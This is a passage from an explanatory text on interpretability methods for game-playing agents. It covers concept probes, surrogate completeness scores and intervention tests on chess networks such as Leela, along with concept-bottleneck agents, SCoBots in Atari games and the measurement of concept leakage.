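2. **Set the zero point.** For a yes/no decision such as castling, use the accuracy of always predicting the engine's most common choice. For the value head, always predict the average evaluation. For a choice among moves, train a surrogate that knows which moves are legal but receives no concepts.
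3. **Compare with random concepts.** Create 99 random sets of the same size as the named set and train a surrogate for each in exactly the same way. If the named set beats all of them, the probability of this happening by luck is 1 in 100. For concept vectors, use random directions in the same layer. For functions such as Stockfish's, one option is to take sums of piece locations with random weights.
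4. **Increase the surrogate's power in steps.** Start with a weighted sum, then add products of pairs of concepts, then try a small neural network and a larger one. Repeat the random comparison each time. Suppose the named concepts score 0.45 with a weighted sum and 0.62 with a large network, while random ones score 0.05 and 0.58. The first comparison is much better evidence for the concepts, because most of the 0.62 is available without them.
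5. **Test the training.** Give each surrogate that rebuilds activations the layer's full activations, and confirm that it scores close to 1. Then shuffle the concept values among the positions, which should bring the score down to about zero. If it doesn't, the zero point may be wrong or test positions may have leaked into the training set.
6. **Report a confidence interval.** If a surrogate agrees with the engine in 66% of 1,000 independent positions and chance is 25%, the score is 0.55, with a 95% interval from about 0.51 to 0.59. If the positions come from only 100 games and those within a game are almost copies of one another, the interval is closer to 0.42 to 0.67. Resampling whole games accounts for this, and repeating the training with different random starting points shows how much the score depends on D.

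## Testing whether the decisions depend on the concepts

A set of concepts can pass all of these checks without affecting the engine's decisions. Suppose an engine's only rule for pushing its h-pawn is to do so whenever the opponent's knight has left f6, where it helps defend a castled king. The knight has left in half of the positions. Stockfish's function rates the king as unsafe in 90% of those positions and in 10% of the rest. A surrogate whose only input is whether the king is unsafe will predict 90% of the engine's decisions, for a chance-corrected score of 0.80. Yet king safety has no effect on this engine, just as species had none on the classifier of black and white pets. Testing the surrogate on new games won't reveal the problem, because the knight's absence and the king's weakness are correlated there too. McGrath and colleagues likewise note that a probe's good accuracy on new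 positions cannot distinguish a concept from something correlated with it. Separating the two requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

### Changing the position

The most direct test changes the board. For the engine above, it has five steps:

1. Choose a position with a safe king and a knight on f6, and record the probability of the pawn push.
2. Move the pawns in front of the king until its safety score drops, leaving the knight where it is.
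3. Recompute the other concepts and discard the edit if any of them changed much.
4. Run the engine on the new position and record the change in the probability.
5. Do the reverse, moving the knight away and adjusting the pawns so that the safety score stays the same.

Across many positions, only the edits to the knight will change this engine's decision. The test doesn't require access to the network's activations, so it also works for the move the engine plays after searching.

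In real chess, most edits would fail step 3. In the earlier pinned-queen example, removing the attacking piece avoids putting the king in check but changes the material. No single edit isolates the concept, but an analyst can use several kinds of edit with different side effects and see whether the decision changes in the same way each time.

Networks such as AlphaZero and Leela also take previous positions as input, so an edited board comes with a history that could not have led to it. When Sandmann and colleagues edited puzzle positions, for example by adding or removing a pawn, they kept the original history. They got similar results when they filled the history with copies of the current position instead. They used only edits that made the winning move much less likely in Leela while barely affecting a weaker network. These edits help show where Leela handles the tactics, but the size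 of their effect isn't evidence of anything, because they were chosen for it.

### Changing the activations

The second test leaves the board alone and changes the activations h at one layer to

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the concept vector and α sets the size and direction of the change. The analyst chooses α on one set of positions, measures the effect on the decisions in another, and repeats the procedure with random vectors. If the concept vector has a much larger effect than the random ones, the later layers respond to something along that direction.

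In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) used this method on a language model that had learned chess only by predicting the next character in game records. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece on that square. If the model relies on an internal board, it should then play as though the piece were gone. The share of its moves that were legal on a board without the piece rose from 40.5% before the edit to 92.0% after it. This is good evidence that the model's moves depend on the representation that the probes found. However, the edit wasn't perfectly selective, since in one example deleting a pawn also made the model's other pawns harder for the probes to distinguish.

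Jiao and colleagues edited Maia-2, the network that predicts human moves, at the low ratings where it does not use concepts that its activations contain. They amplified the features most closely associated with the relevant concept. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when random features were amplified. The probes' average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the edit seems to have changed how much the concepts affected the move rather than how well the network represented them.

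The method also works for concepts that describe an agent's plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Using the agent's internal representations, their probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. They could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different plan by editing those representations.

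### Situations that require the concept

A third approach is to build positions in which an agent succeeds only if it acts as the concept requires. Lovering and colleagues did this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and the first to connect their two sides of the board with a chain wins. The simplest of their nine concepts is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the owner can fill the other and connect the pieces. Six more concepts are patterns that decide whether a player can connect. The last two are dead cells, which cannot affect the result, and captured cells, which effectively belong to one player already. Neither player should fill these cells.

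The researchers tested an AlphaZero-type agent for a 9×9 board at 21 stages of its training. For the probes, they generated 2,500 boards per concept, some with the concept's pattern and some with the same pieces scattered. They then subtracted the accuracy of control probes, trained on boards with the cells shuffled in a fixed way, from the accuracy of the concept probes.

The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. In the bridge test, each player's chain is complete except at the bridge. The opponent plays into one of the bridge's two empty cells, and the agent wins if it takes the other and loses if it doesn't. The threat of losing is necessary because the agent's training rewarded winning but not winning quickly. On boards without this threat, the agent passed the test less often because it sometimes chose a slower win.

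By the end of training, the agent could use all seven connection patterns to win, and the probes could detect them. But the agent's play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search discovers the concepts and the network learns them later by imitating the search. An agent can therefore pass the test before a linear probe can find the concept in its network. This makes sense on boards where the wrong reply soon loses, since a short search can find the right one without representing a bridge. Running the network without the search would test the network itself.

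The agent did worse with dead and captured cells. Even at the end of training, it filled them in 25% of the tests. The probes also detected these concepts less well, so the network may not represent them fully. But filling a dead cell doesn't change the result when the game is already won, and the agent often wasted moves in won positions. From one such position, it took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. It may therefore have failed the tests only because the choice of move didn't matter.

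Lovering and colleagues also acknowledge that all the connection tests involve stopping a chain that is about to win, so an agent might pass them with one general rule. They add that they didn't check whether failing to represent a concept on a particular board led the agent to fail to use it there.

### A solution computed but not played

Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela can calculate a winning line and then choose another move. To see which move each layer favoured, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the policy head. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the network finally chose a different one. Among these puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3%, the winning move was a check in 76.9%, and the network's final choice was a quiet move in 68.3%.

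The intermediate layers might have found these moves by luck or from superficial patterns. Sandmann and colleagues ran three tests for look-ahead, following earlier work on Leela:

- They copied the activations for single squares from an edited board into a run on the original one. The square where the third move of the winning line would land had an unusually large effect on the probability of the first move.
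- They cut one link, through which information passes from the third move's square to the first's. In 61.6% of the puzzles, this had a larger effect than cutting all the other 4,095 links in the same component.
- They trained probes to predict the third move, which reached an accuracy of 79%, compared with 90% for puzzles that the network solved.

These results are strong evidence that the network represents future moves and that these representations affect its preferences. The results don't show that look-ahead produced every intermediate solution. Among puzzles where the network showed signs of look-ahead and ranked the winning move first at the second-to-last layer, cutting the link displaced that move from first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when all the other links were cut.

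To find out what might override the solution, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves would change Stockfish 8's concept values. For layer ℓ, they calculated

Δc(ℓ) = Σ p(m, ℓ) × Δc(m),

where p(m, ℓ) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is the change in the concept after that move. If a layer gives 75% to a move that raises the player's threats by 40 hundredths of a pawn and 25% to one that lowers them by 20, its value for threats is 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 20 = 25.

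They averaged these values over 10,000 positions from computer chess games. The early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats. This pattern fits the quiet moves in the puzzles, but so far it is only a correlation.

The steering experiment described earlier tested whether the decisions depend on the concepts by reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13. This recovered most of the dropped solutions and raised the success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The model solved 519 puzzles it had failed before, but lost 129 it had solved. Steering along random directions, with strengths chosen in the same way, helped much less.

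The result supports the idea that a learned preference for safety overrides the look-ahead. But nearly all of the dropped solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so steering might simply favour such moves. Sandmann and colleagues found that concepts more closely tied to these moves did tend to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45, but steering with the opponent's threats worked much better than this relationship predicts. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than restore dropped solutions.

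The preference for safety could still be sensible in ordinary games. The full network was rated about 600 points higher than the policy from the second-to-last layer, even though the final layer often drops winning moves. Search also corrects most of the errors. With its default settings, Leela played the winning move in 53.7% of these puzzles when it could examine 8 positions, and in 99.1% when it could examine 2,048.

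### When an edit misleads

Edited activations may be unlike anything the network produces in a real game. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a layer of two activations whose natural values fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle's edge, but copying the first activation from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They also tested three common ways of editing language models, and all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

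This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But the edit can also activate a pathway that is inactive in real games, and the network might then behave exactly as the analyst predicted only because of that pathway.

One can check for unnatural edits by comparing them with ordinary variation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edits multiplied the length of a language model's activations by 0.91 to 1.10, about as much as activations naturally varied between inputs. The shift in Leela that recovered most of the dropped solutions was half as long as the average activation. If it was at right angles to the original activations, it turned them by about 27 degrees, a large change. The random directions are a good control for general disruption, but they can't rule out a dormant pathway that only the concept's direction activates.

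Deletion tests have a related problem. They remove concepts in order of importance and measure how quickly the model's performance falls. Some methods for image classifiers paint the relevant pixels grey, while others set the concept's value to zero. Kumar and Ahuja object that this may not remove the concept, may disturb other concepts and may produce unnatural activations. For example, if the value along a concept vector is about 4 without the concept and 6 with it, zero doesn't represent the concept's absence. If the concept is the difference in material in a chess game, zero means that the sides are level, which is itself information about the position.

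The network may also hold the same information elsewhere. In Leela, cutting the first link alone displaced the winning move in 29.9% of the puzzles, and cutting a second link as well raised this to 44.4%, so the first cut had understated how much look-ahead mattered. Some newer methods remove everything that a linear probe could use to detect a concept, though the concept could still survive in a non-linear form. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) mentions several of these methods and stresses that an edit should leave unrelated information intact.

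Replacing an activation with values from other positions is usually better than setting it to zero, though the new value may still combine unnaturally with the other activations. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, used six types of intervention because the choice of replacement can change the conclusion.

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests and use surrogates instead. That seems reasonable for measuring how well an explanation reproduces the output of a final linear layer. But a surrogate for an earlier layer can't show whether the network uses a concept or something correlated with it, so testing that layer still requires interventions.

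### What an intervention adds to a completeness score

An intervention can show that a high completeness score comes from a correlation, as with the knight on f6. But a concept can have a reliable effect and still explain little. Suppose an engine's evaluation is k + 3r, where k is king safety, r is something with no name, and the two are independent and have equal variance. Any change in king safety changes the evaluation by the same amount, but king safety accounts for only 1/(1 + 9) = 10% of the variance in the evaluation.

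Success rates from steering don't measure completeness either. For example, the share of dropped solutions that Sandmann and colleagues recovered covers only puzzles the network got wrong, and it depends on the layer and the strength of the edit. Interventions are easier in agents built so that they must decide through concepts, because researchers can overwrite a concept's value directly, as they have done with a Go agent.

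An analyst can combine the two kinds of evidence by fitting the surrogate on ordinary games and then scoring it on edited positions that break the correlations. In the opening example, the edited positions could make all four combinations of a safe or unsafe king and a present or absent knight equally common. The surrogate that uses only king safety would then be right half the time, and its score would fall from 0.80 to 0. One that also uses the knight would still score 1. The original score still applies to this engine's ordinary positions, because king safety and the knight disagree in only 10% of them.

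## Training an agent that decides through concepts

A trained chess engine doesn't have to use the concepts on an analyst's list. The alternative is to train a new agent that has to base every decision on them. An agent that receives only predicted values for material, mobility and king safety can't respond to anything else in the position, except for information that leaks into those values.

### The concept bottleneck

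Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied this design for image recognition. Their model has two parts. The bottom part, b, predicts concept values from the input x, and the top part, t, computes the answer from those values alone:

ŷ = t(b(x)).

One can give almost any neural network this form by resizing a layer so that it has one unit per concept, then training each unit to match its concept. This requires examples with labels for the concepts as well as the answer. There are three ways to train the two parts:

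- **Independent:** b learns to predict the concept labels, and t learns to predict the answer from the labels themselves. In use, t receives b's predictions, which it never saw in training.
- **Sequential:** b learns as before, and t then learns from b's predictions.
- **Joint:** both parts learn at once, by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

Suppose b often predicts a bone spur in knee X-rays that have none. With independent training, t relies on that prediction anyway, whereas with sequential training it learns to give the prediction less weight. Joint training can also change what b predicts, making the value more useful for the answer but perhaps less faithful to "bone spur". A smaller λ allows a larger change, and at λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network.

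Koh and colleagues tested all three on knee X-rays and photographs of 200 bird species. The models graded the X-rays from 0 to 3 for arthritis using ten clinical concepts, and classified the birds by species using 112 yes/no concepts such as wing colour.

| Training | Error in X-ray grade (root mean square) | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
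| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make the model less accurate on the X-rays, as expected, since radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. It did make the model less accurate on the birds, probably because the model predicted some concepts wrongly. The extra mistakes are poor evidence that the list of 112 concepts was incomplete, because Koh and colleagues had replaced each photograph's concept labels with the majority labels for its species. The correct concept values therefore identify the species exactly, unless two species have the same values for all 112.

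When the researchers corrected two of the predicted concept values in each X-ray, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted values with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. The model's "bone spur" value no longer matched the actual bone spurs, and the top part had learned to predict grades from that mismatched value.

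### From classifiers to agents

An agent usually has no labelled answers to learn from, only rewards. The agent version therefore minimises

L = L_reward + λ L_concept,

where L_reward is the loss of any standard reinforcement learning method and L_concept is the error in the predicted concepts. The policy sees the predicted concepts and nothing else. In a game, a program can usually supply the concept labels during training.

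Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a team of robots to defend a goal in a game of tag. The robots had to predict five kinds of concept, including which opponent to pursue, whether that opponent was close enough to tag and what strategy the other team was following. The researchers report that concept policies won more often and trained more stably than unrestricted ones. They acknowledge that if a policy's only input is concepts, those concepts must be enough to choose the action, which they call a strict assumption in practice.

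Their list of concepts came close to guaranteeing this. The remaining two kinds of concept were the relative position and orientation of every opponent. The robots observed little more than the positions, orientations and velocities of all the players, so the list was bound to be nearly sufficient. For the versions with only the three more strategic concepts, Zabounidis and colleagues added a residual channel.

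*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) used a similar design for a cooking game in which two agents fetch tomatoes, cook soup and deliver it. With λ at 0.5 or below, the concept agents earned as much reward as unrestricted agents trained with the same method. Above 0.75 their reward fell, and at 5 or more it dropped to zero in every kitchen except the simplest, because the concept loss overwhelmed the reward. A bottleneck agent can therefore perform poorly because λ is too high, even if its concepts are adequate.

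Grupen concludes that the matching rewards show the concept set is sufficient. They do show that it is sufficient for cooking soup at that rate, provided the predicted values contain little beyond what the concepts mean. But comparing rewards doesn't show whether the same concepts could predict what the unrestricted agents did.

Other experiments suggest that agents can learn different solutions to the same task. Grupen replaced individual concept values with fixed ones in pairs of agents that had learned to cooperate. Of the concepts about the teammate, only the direction the teammate was facing affected the reward when replaced. Agents trained without that concept relied on whether the teammate was carrying soup to coordinate.

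### SCoBots and the opponent's paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to Atari video games in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their agents, called SCoBots, a program lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. Fixed functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these values, and the researchers converted it into a decision tree that a person can follow. In guided versions, they removed concepts they considered irrelevant and, in games such as Kangaroo and Skiing, added rewards for behaviour they wanted.

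| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

The unguided scores are the fairer comparison, and they match or beat the unrestricted network's in almost every game. However, the SCoBots got nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory, while the unrestricted network had to learn from pixels. The network's scores may also be low for reasons unrelated to concepts. On an older version of the games with different settings, the same kind of network scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. The results are good evidence that objects and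 relations are enough to play these games reasonably well, but only weak evidence that the bottleneck doesn't lower scores.

Whether a set of concepts is enough also depends on the type of model that uses it to make decisions. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations between objects and kept only the objects' properties, the decision trees did worse in six of the nine games. Neural networks can calculate a distance from two positions by themselves, so they did noticeably worse only in Seaquest.

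In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree for this game showed that the unguided SCoBot chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. Over 100,000 frames, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996.

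Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible, though it still played. The scores of both the SCoBot and the unrestricted network dropped to the level of random play. Maps of the pixels that mattered to unrestricted networks had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked sensible and did not reveal the problem. A new SCoBot trained without the opponent among its concepts could play with the opponent visible or hidden.

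The tree suggested a test, which showed that both agents depended on the opponent's paddle. Without that test, the tree would have revealed nothing about the unrestricted network. A bottleneck can help prevent such shortcuts only if they aren't on its list of concepts. Koh and colleagues trained models on images of birds whose backgrounds matched their species, then shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network got the species wrong 63% of the time, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models.

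### When concepts merge different situations

Like a surrogate, a bottleneck agent can't tell apart two positions with the same concept values. This is harmless if the same move is good in both. But if a knight move forks the king and queen in one position and loses the knight in the other, the agent can't reliably choose the right move in both. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) therefore defines a concept as relevant to decisions if removing it would leave the agent unable to distinguish situations that require different actions.

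Their measure uses the value Q(s, a), which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues to follow its policy. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The distance between two states is the largest difference for any action,

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|,

and the abstraction error ε is the largest distance between any two states with identical concept values. If ε is 0, the concepts merge only states in which every action has the same value.

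Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, had already proved a bound for agents that treat similar states as identical. Raman and colleagues apply it to concepts. Compared with the best possible agent, the best agent that follows the merged description loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)².

Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. The highest possible total is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent is sure to come within 2 of the best result. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.02 / 0.0001 = 200, but the total can't exceed 100. Abel and colleagues point out that the bound is meaningless once it reaches the highest possible total. At γ = 0.99, that happens when ε reaches 0.005.

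A small example from Raman and colleagues shows how loose the bound can be. Four states form a ring, and the agent can stay or move one step either way. States 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step, and states 2 and 4 give nothing. If γ is 0.9, the best agent earns a total of 10 when it starts in state 1 or 3 and stays there, and 9 when it starts in state 2 or 4 and has to move first. Its average over the four starting states is 9.5.

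An agent whose only concept is whether the state's number is even can do this. States 1 and 3 have identical values for every action, and so do states 2 and 4, so ε is 0. An agent whose only concept is whether the number is divisible by 3 can identify state 3 but can't distinguish the others. Its best plan is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3, which is worth about 9.1 on average. Staying in state 1 is worth 10 and staying in state 2 is worth 8.1, so ε is 1.9. The bound on the loss is 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380, although the agent never loses more than 0.9.

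The bound is useless for chess, where the only reward is the result of the game. AlphaZero doesn't discount that reward, so γ is 1 and the bound is infinite.

The abstraction error ε is still helpful, but it differs from incompleteness in two ways. First, it depends on the worst pair of merged states, while a completeness score averages over positions, so one rare tactical exception can make ε large while barely changing the score. Second, it measures differences in the values of actions rather than in the agent's choices. Merging a position where a player is a queen ahead with a level one gives a large ε, even if the same move is best in both. But merging two positions where an engine chooses different but almost equally good moves gives a small ε, though no surrogate could predict both choices.

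### Choosing which concepts to keep

Raman and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for choosing a short list from a larger bank of yes/no concepts. It has four steps:

1. Take an agent that has already learned the task, and record the states it visits and its values for each action.
2. Calculate the distance D for every pair of states.
3. Find the list of at most k concepts that minimises the total distance between pairs it fails to separate. The list must also separate a minimum share of the pairs in which the agent chose different actions, which the researchers set at 75%.
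4. Train a new agent that sees only those concepts.

In the ring example, the concept "even" leaves only the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4) together, for a total distance of 0. "Divisible by 3" leaves (1, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 4) together, for a total of 1.9 + 1.9 + 0 = 3.8. With k = 1, the algorithm picks "even".

The researchers prove that one version of the algorithm finds the list with the smallest possible ε. That version can separate a pair of states only if it also separates every pair that is further apart. They dropped this rule in their experiments because it was too restrictive, so the proof doesn't cover the lists they tested.

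They compared the algorithm with choosing concepts at random, choosing the ones that vary most, and a greedy method that adds whichever concept best accounts for the differences in value. Each method could keep a quarter of the concepts in the bank. When the agents received correct concept values, those using the algorithm's choices earned more reward than those using the best alternative in four of five tasks. The advantage was 159% in CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in a grid world with a key and a door, and 5% in the Atari game Boxing. The algorithm did poorly in Pong, but did well there when the agents had to predict the concepts from images.

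CartPole also shows that an agent can do poorly either because its list lacks a concept or because it misjudges the concepts it has. On a scale from 0 to 100, agents with only two concepts never scored above 38, and agents whose concept predictions were 85% accurate never scored above 43. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, the score reached 77. A low score alone doesn't show which problem an agent has.

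The algorithm also recovered the 112 bird concepts that earlier researchers had picked by hand from a set of 312. Simply choosing the concepts that vary most produced the same list, so this result doesn't show that the algorithm is better than that simpler method.

The main limitation for measuring completeness is that the algorithm can select concepts only from the bank. To save computation, it treats states that agree on every concept in the bank as a single state. If two such chess positions require different moves because of a concept missing from the bank, the algorithm won't detect the difference.

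### Why a strong new agent does not explain the old one

If a bottleneck agent, which sees only human concepts, wins as often as the original agent, its concepts are enough to play well. But its results don't show how completely those concepts explain the original's decisions, or whether they can predict its moves, because the new agent may win by other means. For example, if the original always plays the sharper of two equally good moves, a bottleneck agent that always plays the quieter one would get the same results without ever choosing the same move.

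The Pong agents are a real example. The SCoBot that followed the opponent's paddle scored 17.2, and the one that could not see the opponent scored 17.5. The unrestricted network, however, could not play when the opponent was invisible. Someone who had only the second SCoBot might miss this and conclude that the ball and the player's own paddle explain how the network plays.

In an extreme case, Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, made a new policy play Go on a 7×7 board knowing only which of 64 groups the position was in. Pravetz had first trained several agents whose networks each turn the board into 128 numbers, and a clustering algorithm used these numbers to sort positions into the groups. Pravetz calls the groups concepts, but nobody has named them or shown that a player would recognise them. *Escaping Local Views*, a study of teams of agents, warns that concepts a network learns for itself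 may drift into arbitrary codes with no clear connection to what the agent observes. To prevent this, its agents learn to reconstruct their observations from the concepts.

The imitating agent beat GnuGo in at least 98% of games, and its bottleneck version won 98%. But every position fell into the same group while the bottleneck agent played. Its input never changed, so it could not have been responding to the board, except perhaps to which moves were legal. Pravetz describes its play as a constant-action strategy.

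This agent was almost as successful as the original, even though its concept carries no information. The concept would not help anyone predict the original agent's moves, so its completeness score would be 0. The agent probably won because its opponent, GnuGo, was weak. GnuGo's difficulty levels are designed for the full 19×19 board and made no difference on the small one, and Pravetz suggests that consistent play can exploit the program. Not every strategy beats it, though, since random moves won only 3.5% of games.

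The same thing happened when Pravetz transferred a policy between two other agents by matching their groups. A method that matched all 64 groups to a single group won 97.2% of games, while one that kept them distinct won 68.8%.

Pravetz also tested whether the groups affect an agent's moves by replacing the group in each of 500 positions with each of five others. The agent's move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. But the group is the policy's only input, so nothing else could have changed its preferences. The test doesn't show that the groups correspond to ideas about Go, or that the original agent used them.

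In another test, the agent played random legal moves whenever the position belonged to a particular group. For a group that covered 15.4% of positions, this reduced the agent's wins from 100% to 51.8%. For the most common group, with 33.0% of positions, wins fell only to 90.6%. A group's frequency is therefore a poor guide to its importance. However, the first group may contain positions where most moves lose. Playing randomly in any such positions would have a similar effect, even if they shared no concept. The groups are also unstable. When Pravetz repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the results had an agreement score of 0.21, on a scale where chance gives 0 and identical groupings give 1.

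An analyst can use a bottleneck to measure completeness by training it to copy the existing agent's choices instead of to earn reward. The bottleneck is then a surrogate, and the analyst can score how often it agrees with the original agent on new positions. Pravetz trained bottlenecks by imitation for the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. The original agent earned 15.1 points per life, and the bottleneck version earned 0.3, the same as random play. The bottleneck grouped frames without recording which way the ball was moving, so frames that called for opposite paddle movements ended up in the same group. The imitator learned little more than how often the original agent used each action.

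## Information that bypasses the named concepts

A bottleneck that copies an engine's choices measures completeness only if the values passing through it contain only the named concepts. Suppose the only concept is "the enemy king is unsafe", which is true in half of all positions. The engine pushes its h-pawn if the enemy king is unsafe and the knight has left f6. The knight has left f6 in 80% of the positions where the king is unsafe.

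The bottleneck predicts whether the king is unsafe as a number between 0 and 1. It outputs about 0.05 when the king is safe, 0.97 when the king is unsafe and the knight has gone, and 0.91 when the king is unsafe but the knight is still there. Both 0.91 and 0.97 count as "yes", so the predictions are correct in every position. But a policy that pushes the pawn whenever the value is above 0.94 copies the engine perfectly, because the value also depends on whether the knight has gone.

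The engine pushes the pawn in 40% of positions, so always predicting "no push" is right 60% of the time. A surrogate given the true yes/no value does best by predicting a push whenever the king is unsafe, which is right 90% of the time. Its score is (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75. With the predicted values, the score is 1. The concept set then looks complete even though it includes nothing about the knight. The extra 0.25 comes from leakage, which is information about the decision that passes through concept values without being part of what the concepts mean.

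Concept values can carry extra information without anyone designing them to. A network may assign a higher probability to "the king is unsafe" when a defender has gone, so that value also carries information about the defender. Joint training also rewards any change in the concept values that helps the policy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the problem with two terms from information theory. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Training a network to predict king safety encourages sufficiency but does little to enforce minimality.

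### How researchers found the problem

The first detailed studies appeared in 2021, a year after Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottlenecks. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, which included the experiment with random boundaries described earlier, also showed that the obvious remedies do not fully work. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) examined which parts of an image affected each predicted concept and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A model can therefore predict "wing colour" accurately without relying on the wing.

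Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied why models do better when they decide from predicted probabilities than from true concept values. One cause is that the list of concepts is too short for the task, so they added a separate channel for the missing information. They also had the model predict yes/no concepts one after another, so each prediction could depend on the earlier ones.

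### Testing for leakage

The simplest test is to round the concept values to yes or no and train the policy again. In the example, this reduces the score from 1 to 0.75. But rounded values can also leak information if the predictor's mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can use. Suppose the predictor learns to answer "no" whenever the knight is still on f6, even if the king is unsafe. It is then wrong in only 10% of positions, which looks like ordinary error, and the policy can again copy the engine perfectly.

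Grupen tested for leakage in teams of agents by replacing each agent's concept estimates with the true values from the game. An agent that does worse with the true values was probably relying on something else in its estimates, though it might also do worse because it has never received an exact 0 or 1. Grupen also compared joint training with sequential training, in which the policy learns from a finished concept predictor. Similar performance under both would be weaker evidence against leakage, because a policy trained sequentially can also exploit small differences between concept estimates, such as 0.91 and 0.97.

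A fairer comparison trains one new classifier on the true values and another on the predicted ones. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) does this with linear classifiers, using the first concept, then the first two, and so on. Its leakage score is based on the average advantage of the predicted values, with any disadvantage counted as zero. Mistakes in the predicted concepts can hide leakage, however. If leakage raises accuracy by five points and mistakes lower it by five, the classifiers do equally well and the score is 0.

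One can also train the model on concepts that ought to be useless. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, built image classifiers whose concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. Both were more than 85% accurate on photographs in 100 classes. The reason is partly algebraic. In many recent models, one matrix A turns the image's activations z into concept values and another matrix B turns those into class scores:

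B(Az) = (BA)z.

The product BA is a single matrix. If there are enough concepts, training can choose B so that BA is close to the best linear classifier for z, whatever the concepts are. Random directions have the same effect in explanations of trained models.

Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step before the concept values, so the two matrices no longer merge into one. Accuracy then depends more on the choice of concepts. Leakage is still possible because the concept values are continuous and can vary in ways unrelated to their names.

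They also propose a check to run before training. It converts an image's similarity to each concept into shares that add up to 1, then computes their entropy, which is low when a few concepts have most of the total. With four concepts, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17, while four equal shares have an entropy of 1.39. Random terms tend to give more equal shares. The check can help reject an irrelevant list of concepts, but a list that described pawn structure well and left out the kings might pass easily.

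### Measuring leakage as information

Recent work measures directly how much the predicted concepts reveal about the decision to someone who already knows the true ones. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the decision, c is the list of true concept values and ĉ is the list of predicted ones. H is the uncertainty that remains about the decision, which is 0 if the decision is certain and 1 bit if it is a coin toss.

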